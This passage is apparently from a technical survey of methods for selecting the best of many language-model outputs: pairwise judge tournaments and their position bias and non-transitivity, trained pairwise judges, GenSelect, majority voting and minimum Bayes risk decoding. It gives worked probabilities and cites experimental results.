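The formats agree because this judge is perfectly consistent, meaning its verdicts could come from a hidden score for each candidate. The candidate with the highest score then wins any tournament. Best-of-N returned A and then F, so in this pool the reward model overrates F, while the judge overrates E. The choice of format matters when verdicts are noisy or contradict one another.

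### What a larger pool does to a knockout

Suppose exactly one candidate is the best, and the judge prefers it to any opponent with probability p, independently in each match. If N is a power of two, the best candidate must win log₂ N matches in a row, so it survives with probability

p^(log₂ N)

For p = 0.8, the best candidate wins the knockout with probability 0.51 at N = 8, 0.41 at N = 16 and 0.26 at N = 64. This is still far better than a random choice, which finds the best of 64 candidates less than 2% of the time. But if no other candidate has any value, recovery falls from 44% at N = 8 to 37% at N = 16 and 25% at N = 64.

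Champion-against-challenger selection does worse, because an early champion has to beat nearly everyone who arrives later. If the best candidate arrives at a random point, the same judge selects it with probability 0.42 at N = 8, 0.24 at N = 16 and 0.06 at N = 64. A round robin benefits from the additional matches. If the other 63 candidates are evenly matched, the best one wins about 50 matches, while the others average 31 and the luckiest of them wins about 40. The best candidate therefore almost always comes first, as long as the judge's errors are independent.

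On tasks with right and wrong answers, losing one correct candidate does no harm if another one wins. Let c be the share of correct candidates at the start of a round, and p the probability that the judge picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct. The winner of a match is correct if both candidates are correct, which has probability c², or if exactly one is correct and the judge picks it. Exactly one is correct with probability 2c(1 − c), so the share after the round is

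c² + 2pc(1 − c) = c + (2p − 1) × c(1 − c)

The table starts from c = 0.3 and adds one round for each doubling of the pool.

| N | Oracle selection | Knockout, p = 0.8 | Knockout, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

With p = 0.8, recovery rises from about 60% at N = 2 to 78% at N = 16. This knockout does better than one with a single best candidate because a larger pool contains more correct candidates, and any of them can win. With p = 0.4, the judge is wrong slightly more often than right, so every round makes the result worse.

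A larger pool therefore makes the tournament more likely to select whichever kind of answer the judge favours. Benchmark accuracy averages over prompts of both kinds, so as N grows, it approaches the share of prompts on which p is above one half, even if the pool nearly always contains a correct answer.

### When success is provable

Chen and colleagues proved a scaling law from this recurrence. For a given problem, they assume that

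- the generator produces a correct answer with some probability g greater than zero, and
- for every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, the judge picks the correct one with probability at least p, where p is greater than 0.5.

A knockout's accuracy then approaches 100% as N grows, even with one query per match. The chance of failure shrinks as a power of N, and with p = 0.8, doubling a large pool multiplies that chance by about 2(1 − p) = 0.4.

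If the selector also asks K times per match, the chance of failure is at most

(1 − g)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(p − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct answer. The second, in which the half-brackets mean rounding up, covers the chance that a correct candidate loses one of its matches. This bound is cautious. For 64 candidates and p = 0.8, the second term falls below 5% only at K = 27 queries per match, though 13 would be enough.

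The assumption is demanding because it must hold for every possible pair, so one wrong answer that the judge usually prefers to the correct ones is enough to violate it. For the round robin, Chen and colleagues instead assume that some correct answers have a higher average win rate against the generator's typical output than any incorrect answer has. This allows a correct answer to lose regularly to a particular opponent.

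They give examples in which only one of the two assumptions holds. Suppose the generator produces a correct answer A 20% of the time, a wrong answer B 20% of the time and another wrong answer C 60% of the time. If A beats both B and C in 60% of matches and B beats C in 90%, A's average win rate is 58% and B's is 72%, so a large round robin returns B. A knockout's chance of returning A rises slowly with N and is 44% at N = 64.

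B leads only because of its easy wins over C. If C made up less than a quarter of the generator's answers, A would have the higher win rate. If each answer were scored in isolation, the number of Cs in the pool would not affect whether A or B ranked higher.

In the other example, B beats A in 60% of matches, A beats C in 90%, and B and C are evenly matched. A now has the highest average win rate, so a large round robin returns it. Applying the recurrence to all three answers gives a knockout accuracy that rises from 20% to 63% at N = 64, then drops to 49% at N = 1,024 and eventually to zero. A does well while there are many Cs to beat, but in later rounds it mostly meets B. A knockout can therefore produce the same rise and fall in accuracy as an over-optimised reward model.

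Chen and colleagues tested both formats on GPQA, the larger set that includes GPQA-Diamond. Two open models with about 70 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, generated and judged the candidates. The knockout's accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. On the problems where the judges had favoured correct answers in an earlier run, it rose from 55% to about 80% and then levelled off. The round robin's accuracy rose from 45% to 53% with 16 candidates, and the two formats differed little when given the same pool. The plateaus fit the recurrence, which predicts gains only on prompts where the judge is right more often than not.

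### Position bias

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small judge models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The two orders produced conflicting verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B. Some of these conflicts are due to chance, since a judge can also change its verdict when the order stays the same.

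*BayesJudge* (2026) measured which position judges favour when they compare summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries for 908 pairs, and for 87% of these it chose whichever summary was shown second each time. GPT-4o-mini did the same for 83% of its 329 order-dependent pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and favoured the second position much less strongly.

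In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite bias, favouring the first answer on 21 of 29 questions from a range of subjects. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and correct for it everywhere. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the bias depends on the task and is strongest when two answers are close in quality. Close pairs are common in the last rounds of a knockout, and the Swiss system is designed to produce them.

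Randomizing or balancing the order of the two candidates turns position bias into noise. Suppose the judge chooses by position on 40% of pairs and is right 90% of the time on the rest. In random order, it is right with probability p = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Position bias alone can lower p towards one half but not below it, so a larger pool still helps, but more slowly.

A fixed order is more dangerous. Suppose a champion-against-challenger selector always shows the champion first. If this judge is biased towards the first position, a better challenger wins only 54% of the time. If it is biased towards the second, a worse challenger wins 46% of the time, and the final choice depends mostly on which candidates were compared last.

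### Verdicts that go in circles

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When verdicts are *non-transitive* like this, the winner depends on the tournament format and how the candidates are paired. In a knockout among these three, the candidate that advances unopposed in the first round wins the final. In champion-against-challenger selection, the last candidate to enter wins. A round robin reveals the cycle because each candidate wins once, but choosing a winner still requires a tie-break.

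Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles among three models' answers to the same instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, cycles appeared on 4.0% of instructions when the models clearly differed in strength and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, they appeared on 21% to 23% of instructions, whichever models were compared. Choosing the winner of each pair at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. Both judges are old models, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

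Larger pools have many more opportunities for cycles, since four candidates form four groups of three but 16 form 560. At a rate of 8.5%, a pool of 16 would contain almost 50 cycles. Most would involve only losing candidates and do no harm. But the leading candidates tend to be close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles among candidates of similar quality.

Position bias causes some of these contradictions. Averaging verdicts over both orders, rather than picking one order at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles, as that model's verdicts depended so much on position that little remained after averaging. Cycles also occurred when every verdict stayed the same in both orders, so position isn't the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs of similar answers.

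Having the judge reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more cycles with written reasoning, even though accuracy was higher, so a more accurate judge can be less consistent. Scores given to each output separately can never form a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order, but that order may still be wrong.

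Xu and colleagues recommend playing a full round robin and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results. Unlike in reward-model training, the fit estimates a strength for each competitor. When they ranked 20 language models this way, the rankings agreed more closely with human votes than rankings based on one fixed opponent. The method averages out contradictory verdicts but can't identify which of them were wrong.

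### Why asking again does not remove a systematic error

Yagubyan gave each comparison to a judge 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, and for one question 56% did. Every pair consisted of two good answers. When the two judges scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A judge forced to choose can therefore pick a winner based on very little evidence.

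Repeating the query makes such verdicts more stable. A majority of 11 queries matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average. If a judge's errors are independent and p = 0.8, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, and the best of 64 candidates wins a knockout with probability 0.70, compared with 0.26 with a single query per match.

But a stable verdict can be wrong. If the judge prefers the wrong answer on 40% of queries for some pair, a majority vote over 11 queries is wrong 25% of the time, and the error rate falls towards zero as queries are added. At 60%, the vote is wrong 75% of the time, and adding queries raises the error rate towards 100%.

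Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured the two kinds of error separately. If a scoring procedure ranks a wrong answer at or above a correct one with probability e, they write

e = e² + e(1 − e)

The first part is squared bias, and the second is variance, which is zero when the procedure always gives the same result for that pair. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, evaluated their own answers in mathematics, programming and puzzles, with 128 candidates per problem. More judging kept reducing variance, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. By extrapolation, bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

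Accuracy also levelled off. Their best method, which scores random groups of four candidates together and averages over many regroupings, stopped an average of 14.3 percentage points below oracle selection. The problem isn't limited to small models, as Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped about 9 points below the oracle when choosing among eight attempts at command-line tasks. With the Swiss system of Singh and colleagues, the gap to the oracle widened as N grew. The gap can widen while recovery stays steady, but the widening rules out the idea that more judging eventually closes it.

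Experiments by Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. Two queries per match were enough with one judge model and four with two, the minimum for each model to see the pair in both orders. More queries made little difference, partly because the judges ran at a low temperature, which makes repeated outputs nearly identical.

Changing the query or the judge can help where repeating the same query does not. Swapping the order of the answers exposes position bias. A different judge model may not share the first one's mistakes, although adding votes will not correct an error that all the judges share. In a preliminary test, Buvanesh and colleagues found that other judges could reduce the bias in Qwen3.5-4B's rankings.

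### A judge trained for knockouts

Most of the judges described so far were general models working from a prompt. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge matches between answers to mathematics problems. They ran 343,000 knockouts with Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge and kept the matches in which it had assessed both answers correctly. After removing badly formatted examples, they trained on the remaining 432,000.

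PairJudge RM reasons about both answers and then marks each one correct or incorrect. Its knockout has some unusual rules:

- Only candidates with different final answers play each other.
- If the judge marks one answer correct and the other incorrect, the correct one advances.
- If it marks both correct, one advances at random.
- If it marks both incorrect, both drop out.
- The knockout ends early if all remaining candidates have the same final answer.

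Removing both candidates keeps a wrong answer from advancing just because its opponent is also wrong. But an overly strict judge could reject every candidate, so a practical system needs a fallback.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is right 42.0% of the time on a single attempt. EurusRM-7B had the highest average on this benchmark among the reward models that scored each whole answer separately.

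| Selector | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairJudge RM, knockout | 61.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Majority vote | 57.0 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| EurusRM-7B, isolated scoring | 55.2 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Pair-Preference-Llama3-8B, pairwise | 48.0 | 47.6 | 49.0 |

PairJudge RM kept improving up to N = 64, while the majority vote levelled off and the reward model declined slightly. With answers from Llama-3.1-70B, it also improved from 72.2% to 77.4%. With answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which starts at 73.6%, it stayed at about 80%. Its advantage was smaller on the harder problems of Olympiad Bench, where the majority vote beat it in two of nine settings.

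Pairwise input alone doesn't explain these results, because Pair-Preference-Llama3-8B also takes two answers as input and did worse than the reward model. Pair-Preference-Llama3-8B outputs scores without written reasoning, while PairJudge RM writes out its reasoning, was trained on a large set of mathematical examples, and uses rules that take account of agreement between final answers.

A second experiment removes some of these differences. Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise judge and an isolated critic on the same problems with the same amount of computation, and both wrote out their reasoning. The pairwise judge correctly identified whether answers were right or wrong 70.4% of the time on MATH-500, compared with 67.7% for the critic. On Olympiad Bench the figures were 64.2% and 56.9%. This comparison still slightly favours the pairwise judge, because the two answers it compared always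 differed, so at least one had to be wrong. The critic had no such information.

### Comparing many candidates at once

A judge can also read more than two candidates at a time. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) gave a reasoning model summaries of up to 16 solutions in one prompt and asked it to pick the best. For 64 candidates, it used four 16-way matches and a final among the four winners. The judge needed no special training, though *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) has since used reinforcement learning to teach small models the same task.

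The GenSelect tests used 256 problems from recent mathematics competitions. The reasoning model QwQ-32B generated 64 solutions per problem and judged them. Recovery here is calculated using QwQ-32B's single-attempt accuracy, 60.0%, as the accuracy of picking a solution at random.

| Selector, N = 64 | Accuracy (%) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 66.8 | 27% |
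| Majority vote | 68.4 | 33% |
| QwQ-32B judging each solution in isolation | 69.1 | 36% |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1 | 48% |
| GenSelect, vote over eight runs | 73.4 | 53% |
| Oracle selection | 85.2 | 100% |

The comparison between the two uses of QwQ-32B is the most informative, because the judge and the solutions are the same in both. Showing the judge the candidates together raised recovery from 36% to 48%. Eight runs instead of one added only five points, and about half of the possible gain was still not recovered.

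Accuracy barely changed with group size, staying between 72.1% and 72.6% whether the judge compared 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions at a time. Larger pools did help. When GenSelect was run as many times as there were solutions and the results were put to a vote, QwQ-32B scored 69.5% with 4 or 8 solutions and 71.9% with 16. The stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 82.4% with 4, 85.9% with 8 and 87.1% with 16. Toshniwal and colleagues report the oracle's accuracy only for 64 solutions, so we can't tell from these gains whether recovery held steady.

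Large groups can increase some judges' bias. Buvanesh and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B ranked candidates better in groups than in isolation, but that groups of eight increased its bias on programming problems. They settled on groups of four.

Reward models can compare candidates too. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, trained one to read all the answers about an image or video together and score each one. On a test with four answers per image, it picked the best one 52.5% of the time, compared with 41.2% for a version that scored each answer in isolation. The model reads from left to right, so an answer's score can reflect earlier answers but not later ones. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to discourage position bias, which doesn't arise when a reward model sees only one answer at a time.

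## Minimum Bayes risk: picking the answer most like the others

Reward models and pairwise judges fail when they rate a bad answer as good. MBR uses only the agreement among candidates, and it assumes that an answer the generator produces often, even in different words, is more likely to be good.

### The rule and its sampling estimate

Write u(h, y) for the utility of answer h when compared with answer y. The expected utility of h is

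U(h) = the average of u(h, y) over answers y drawn from the generator

MBR returns the answer h with the highest U(h). The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. If loss is negative utility, the answer with the highest expected utility has the lowest risk.

Nobody can average over every answer a language model might write, so the selector averages over n sampled answers instead:

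Û(h) = (u(h, y₁) + … + u(h, yₙ)) / n

The samples y₁ to yₙ form the *evidence set*, and the answers that may be returned form the *hypothesis set*. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that using different sets can help, because the evidence should represent everything the generator tends to produce, including poor answers, while the hypotheses should include only answers worth returning. For instance, a system could use 100 samples as evidence but choose its answer from only the 20 with the highest reward scores.

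Usually the same N candidates serve as both the answers to choose from and the references they are compared against. Comparing each candidate with itself then doesn't affect the choice under most utility functions, because it adds the same amount to every score. As in a full round robin, the selector has to compare every pair, and a pool of 128 has 8,128 pairs.

### Utility functions

The simplest utility functions count shared words. BLEU, an old metric from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Such metrics take little compute, but they give low scores to answers that say the same thing in different words.

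*Embedding similarity* handles paraphrase better. A model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the utility is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. BERTScore makes a similar comparison word by word. Translation researchers also use trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX, which compare a translation with a reference to predict how a human would rate it. MBR uses another candidate as the reference.

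For tasks with short final answers, an exact-match utility makes Û(h) the share of the pool that agrees with h, so MBR picks the most common answer. This is usually called majority voting, though the winner may have less than half the votes. Bertsch and colleagues point out that *self-consistency*, the usual name for voting over a language model's reasoned answers, is therefore a special case of MBR. A similar utility for programs runs two of them on the same inputs and checks whether the outputs match.

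A language-model judge can also act as the utility function, grading one candidate with another as the reference. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, note that Wu and colleagues got strong results this way but had to approximate the judge, because querying it for every pair takes too much compute. The grade can reflect the judge's own opinion of the answer as well as the answer's agreement with the reference, so this version of MBR is partly a quality judgement.

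The utility function determines what "typical" means. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) derives the ideal answer for several utility functions. With exact match, it is the most common answer, and with cosine similarity, it is the average direction of the answers' vectors. If each answer is a set of items and the loss counts mismatched items, the ideal answer contains every item that appears in at least half the samples.

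Tomov and colleagues construct this ideal answer instead of picking a candidate. Suppose the question is which oceans border the United States, and the three candidates are "Pacific and Atlantic", "Atlantic and Arctic", and "Pacific and Arctic". Each ocean appears in two of the three candidates, so the constructed answer names all three. That answer is correct, and no candidate gave it. The method works only for answers with a structure that a program can combine.

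### The invented pool

The table gives each candidate's average similarity to the others.

| Candidate | True quality | Five candidates | After F arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| B | 6 | 0.475 | 0.40 |
| C | 6 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| D | 5 | 0.425 | 0.36 |
| E | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| F | 2 | – | 0.10 |

B wins both times, with a recovery of about 0.17 and then 0.33. E's confident style, which won it every tournament, has no effect here, and neither does F's high reward score. A is better than B, C and D but loses because it differs from them.

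MBR can't select an unusual candidate unless others resemble it, whereas best-of-N can select a candidate just because it was overrated. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes this contrast for a selector that scored each answer by the geometry of the model's internal representation. The selector did worse at larger N, as outliers with extreme scores appeared, while a larger pool strengthened the majority vote. Some selectors add an agreement term to a reward score to gain the same resistance to outliers.

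### What a larger pool does to a vote

A larger evidence set makes Û(h) a less noisy estimate of U(h), and a larger hypothesis set offers more answers to choose from. Both move the choice towards the answer that agrees most with the generator's output, which may be a good or bad answer depending on the generator.

Suppose a generator gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various rarely repeated answers the other 10%. The table shows how often a majority vote is right, with ties broken at random, both in this case and with the 40% and 50% swapped.

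| N | Oracle selection, correct answer at 40% | Vote, correct at 40%, wrong at 50% | Vote, correct at 50%, wrong at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 41% | 57% |
| 16 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 64 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 256 | 100% | 5% | 95% |

In the first case, recovery falls from about −0.1 at N = 16 to about −0.6 at N = 256, because a larger vote more reliably identifies the most common answer, which is wrong. The quality of the candidates doesn't change.

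*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives an upper limit on how often a vote can pick a correct answer with share c when a wrong answer has a larger share w:

exp(−N × (√w − √c)²)

For shares of 50% and 40%, this limit halves with every 124 extra samples and falls below 1% at about N = 830. The true decline is faster. In the other direction, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

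1 − (number of possible answers − 1) × exp(−Nγ²/2)

where γ is the leading answer's margin over the runner-up. Under this bound, halving the margin means that the vote needs four times as many samples to be equally reliable.

Voting accuracy on a whole benchmark can therefore rise and then fall as N grows. If half the problems are like the 40%/50% case and the other half are easier, with the correct answer at 70% and one wrong answer at 20%, accuracy is 55% at N = 1. It rises to about 66% at N = 16 because voting improves quickly on the easier problems, but falls to 52% by N = 256 as accuracy on the harder half slowly declines.

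### The modal ceiling

As N grows, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems whose most common answer (the mode) is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the *modal ceiling*, and more sampling does not raise it.

In the MATH-500 data described earlier, Bay and Yearick found that the vote had almost reached its ceiling of 45% by N = 64. Many of the 256 answers to a typical problem were also repeats. The median effective number of answers, a measure of variety equal to 1 / Σp², where p is each answer's share, was about 13. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's vote levelled off at 87% while coverage reached 100%.

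The correct answer can win the vote with a small share of the samples if the wrong answers are scattered. On MATH-500, a single sample was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but the vote was right on 45%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually gets wrong, but with many different wrong answers.

For the same reason, a record of which samples were right isn't enough to predict the result of a vote. If four of nine answers are correct and the other five are all different, the correct answer wins, but if those five are identical, it loses. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes this point about published sampling logs, many of which contain only right-or-wrong marks. It also shows that the counts of each answer are enough to calculate voting accuracy exactly.

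Bay and Yearick suggest that sampling for a vote should stop at around the effective number of answers, or a small multiple of it. That is reasonable on average, but it fails when the two leading answers are close, because the margin between them matters more than the variety of the other answers. In the 40%/50% example, the effective number of answers is about 2.4, yet at N = 64 the vote returns the less common answer a fifth of the time.

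The same analysis deals with a common worry, that samples from one model are too alike to count as separate votes. If the results of any two samples have correlation ρ, then N samples contain as much information about average accuracy as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In Brown and colleagues' data, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 samples per problem were worth only about two. This applies to estimating a model's score on a benchmark, where samples are alike mainly because they share a problem that is easy or hard. For a fixed problem, Bay and Yearick measured a correlation of just 0.0007. Repeated samples are thus nearly independent votes, and the ceiling comes from what most of them vote for.

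### Duplicates and the choice of evidence

A majority vote counts duplicates, and duplicates matter as much when the answers are free text. If we add three identical copies of F to the invented pool instead of one, F's average similarity rises to 0.36 and B's falls to 0.31, so F wins and recovery drops to −0.6. Adding two more copies of A to the original five candidates would also make A win.

Removing duplicates is a mistake if they reflect how often the generator really gives an answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) keeps every copy because dropping repeats would give a rare answer the same weight as a common one. But duplicates can make an answer look more common than it is when the sampling method creates them. A low temperature or a search for the single most probable text can fill the evidence set with near-copies of one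 answer.

*On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding* (2024) isolates this effect in German-to-English translation by changing the evidence but not how the candidates are sampled. Evidence from beam search, which looks for high-probability texts, gave a score of 57.2 on a COMET metric. Sampling that excluded only the least likely words gave 59.7, and a stricter version gave 57.8. Unrestricted sampling gave 58.8, so the evidence most faithful to the model's own distribution isn't always the best.

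Evidence can also come from several models. Daheim and colleagues recommend this when a single model may poorly represent the range of good answers, for example because it had little training data. They found that the benefit was larger when the models' outputs differed more.

### Errors that most candidates share

Shared errors are the most serious problem for MBR because they look the same as agreement on a correct answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether written reasoning makes shared errors more common. The study used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba that can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, so only the reasoning differed. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks, with models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem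 matched.

Reasoning raised that rate in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500 it went from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. Wrong answers that agree are harder to outvote, but reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples cut the error rate by about a quarter for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

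Weighting the votes by the model's own confidence did not solve the problem, since models tend to be confident in the errors they repeat. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, benchmark and model, and weighting did not reliably beat the plain vote in any of them.

On multiple-choice questions, samples can also agree on a position in the list instead of on an answer. Althoubi cites a test by Ding (2026) in which shuffling the options lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 50% to 29%. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed, though students collected these data without recording the exact model versions.

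Using different models as voters helps only if they make different mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. This comparison favors the single model, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses a mathematical model of voting to reach the same conclusion, that mixing models improves selection only to the extent that it makes their errors less correlated.

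### Over-fitting to the utility metric

Bertsch and colleagues list several biases that MBR inherits from its utility function. With BLEU, it favours short translations. With COMET, it makes more mistakes in names and numbers, because COMET is barely sensitive to such mistakes. As in best-of-N, a larger hypothesis set makes it more likely that the metric overestimates the winner's quality.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, to produce 128 translations of each text, then used MBR to choose among them with each of a dozen metrics in turn. Translations scored best on each metric when they had been chosen with that same metric. Choosing with MetricX cut the MetricX error score from 1.58 for greedy translations to 0.66.

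Scoring the results with a different metric did not reveal the over-fitting, although researchers had often assumed it would. XCOMET-XXL, another trained metric, also scored the translations chosen with MetricX higher than greedy translations, by 85.5 to 82.3. Kovacs and colleagues then had human raters mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing with a single metric generally gave no improvement over greedy translation, and for Chinese to English, the translations chosen with MetricX were significantly worse. Choosing with metrics that score each translation without a reference, a form of isolated scoring, did no better.

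One source text says that a seller hasn't shipped an item yet and can do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation saying that the seller didn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that such choices occur because MetricX compares each candidate with other candidates and not with the source text, so a fluent mistranslation that many candidates share gets a high score.

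Combining metrics worked better. Each metric ranked all 128 candidates, and the selector returned the one with the best average rank. Human raters found these translations significantly better than greedy ones, presumably because the metrics miss different errors. However, only one person rated each translation, and earlier studies found that people did prefer single-metric MBR to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues think those earlier gains came largely from more fluent wording, which newer generators already produce without MBR.

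### What the convergence guarantees promise

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compare the chosen answer with the one that would agree best with what humans write. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in expected utility is at most

3√(log(1/δ)/n) + 36√(d log d)/n + 2W

where n is the number of evidence samples, d is the length of the embedding vectors, and W is the distance between the generator's distribution and the human one. The first two terms reflect sampling noise. For large n the first one dominates, and halving it takes four times as many samples.

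W does not depend on n, so if the generator's typical answer differs from the typical human answer, sampling more can't correct the difference. Ichihara and colleagues prove a related bound for an imperfect utility function, with an extra term for the function's errors that also doesn't shrink as n grows.

The result is better at explaining how fast the output improves than how much it improves. Utilities in this theory can't exceed 1, but with vectors of length 768, a common size, and δ = 0.05, the noise terms alone exceed 1 until n reaches nearly 3,000. The proof also requires the utility to be a simple product of two vectors, which rules out COMET and MetricX. Even if the bound reached zero, it would guarantee only the answer closest to what people usually write, so an unusually good answer such as A would still lose.

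### Pools with several kinds of answer

Some prompts have several good answers of different kinds, so the answer with the highest average similarity may be a poor compromise. In an example from Eikema and colleagues, a customer's router keeps dropping its connection, and the prompt asks for either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR picked a candidate that mixed the two, because it was somewhat similar to everything in the pool.

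To measure the problem, they built 3,000 pools of candidates with a known mix of types, such as questions and offers in a dialogue, or lists and paragraphs in reply to an instruction. The MBR winner would also have won among candidates of its own type in 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT, a trained similarity metric.

They tested three changes to the utility function:

- Ignore any similarity below a threshold, so that distant candidates have no influence.
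- Sort the candidates into clusters and apply MBR within the largest one.
- Multiply each similarity by a second one, from a model trained to recognise the type of answer.

The clustering and type-recognition methods raised those percentages by 28 to 39 points, and the threshold raised them by 6 to 12. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, the threshold raised the single-turn win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, a difference of 11 prompts, with a small model as judge. In longer conversations the threshold slightly lowered the win rate, and on the larger AlpacaEval benchmark no method changed it by more than half a point.

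These changes keep MBR from averaging over incompatible answers, but the largest group still determines which answer it picks. With a threshold of 0.5, MBR would still pick B from the invented pool, and A's average similarity would fall to zero.

### When consensus is a good guide

Agreement is informative when wrong answers are scattered, and Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turn this into a threshold. Let c be the share of the correct answer and w the share of the most common wrong one. Errors are *diffuse at level L* if

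w ≤ (1 − c) / L

If a wrong answer leads the vote, its share is w, which can't exceed 1/L. Any answer with a share above 1/L must be correct. When errors split evenly between two wrong answers, L is 2, so a share above half is enough. When all errors are the same, L is 1, and no level of agreement can prove an answer correct. In the 40%/50% example, L is 1.2, so only a share above 83% would prove an answer correct.

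Khanbayov and Kurban estimated L for three models that answer questions about charts, using several drawings of the same data. Where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%. About half of those cases would need a higher threshold. Calculating L requires the correct answers, so a developer has to measure it on labelled problems and hope that new ones are similar.

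Small pools also exaggerate agreement, because the leading answer's lead is partly luck. If two answers are equally likely, the leader among eight samples has an average share of 64%, although its true probability is 50%. Agreement also loses its value as evidence if developers train for it. When Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a model on its own consensus answers, accuracy fell in all five runs. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards agreement whether or not the shared answer is right and so removes the variation among answers that had made agreement informative.

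## Why comparison can amplify misleading features, and when isolated scoring is misled too

Consensus fails when many candidates share an error, whereas comparison can fail because the other answers can affect how a selector ranks a given one. Isolated scoring prevents this by design. Experiments with language-model judges partly support the view that it is safer when answers are confident, long-winded or flattering, but reward models also have strong biases.

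### What a new candidate can change

If a reward model scores output A higher than output B, A ranks above B in every pool that contains both. Decision theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With MBR, adding a candidate can change which of two existing answers ranks higher. In the invented pool, B beats C with average similarities of 0.475 and 0.45. Suppose we add a candidate G with a similarity of 0.5 to C, 0.2 to B and 0.1 to everything else. C's average rises to 0.46 and B's falls to 0.42, so MBR now returns C, although neither B nor C has changed and G has no chance of winning.

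Round robins also lack this property unless the judge is perfectly consistent, because easy wins over a third answer can decide which of the other two ranks higher.

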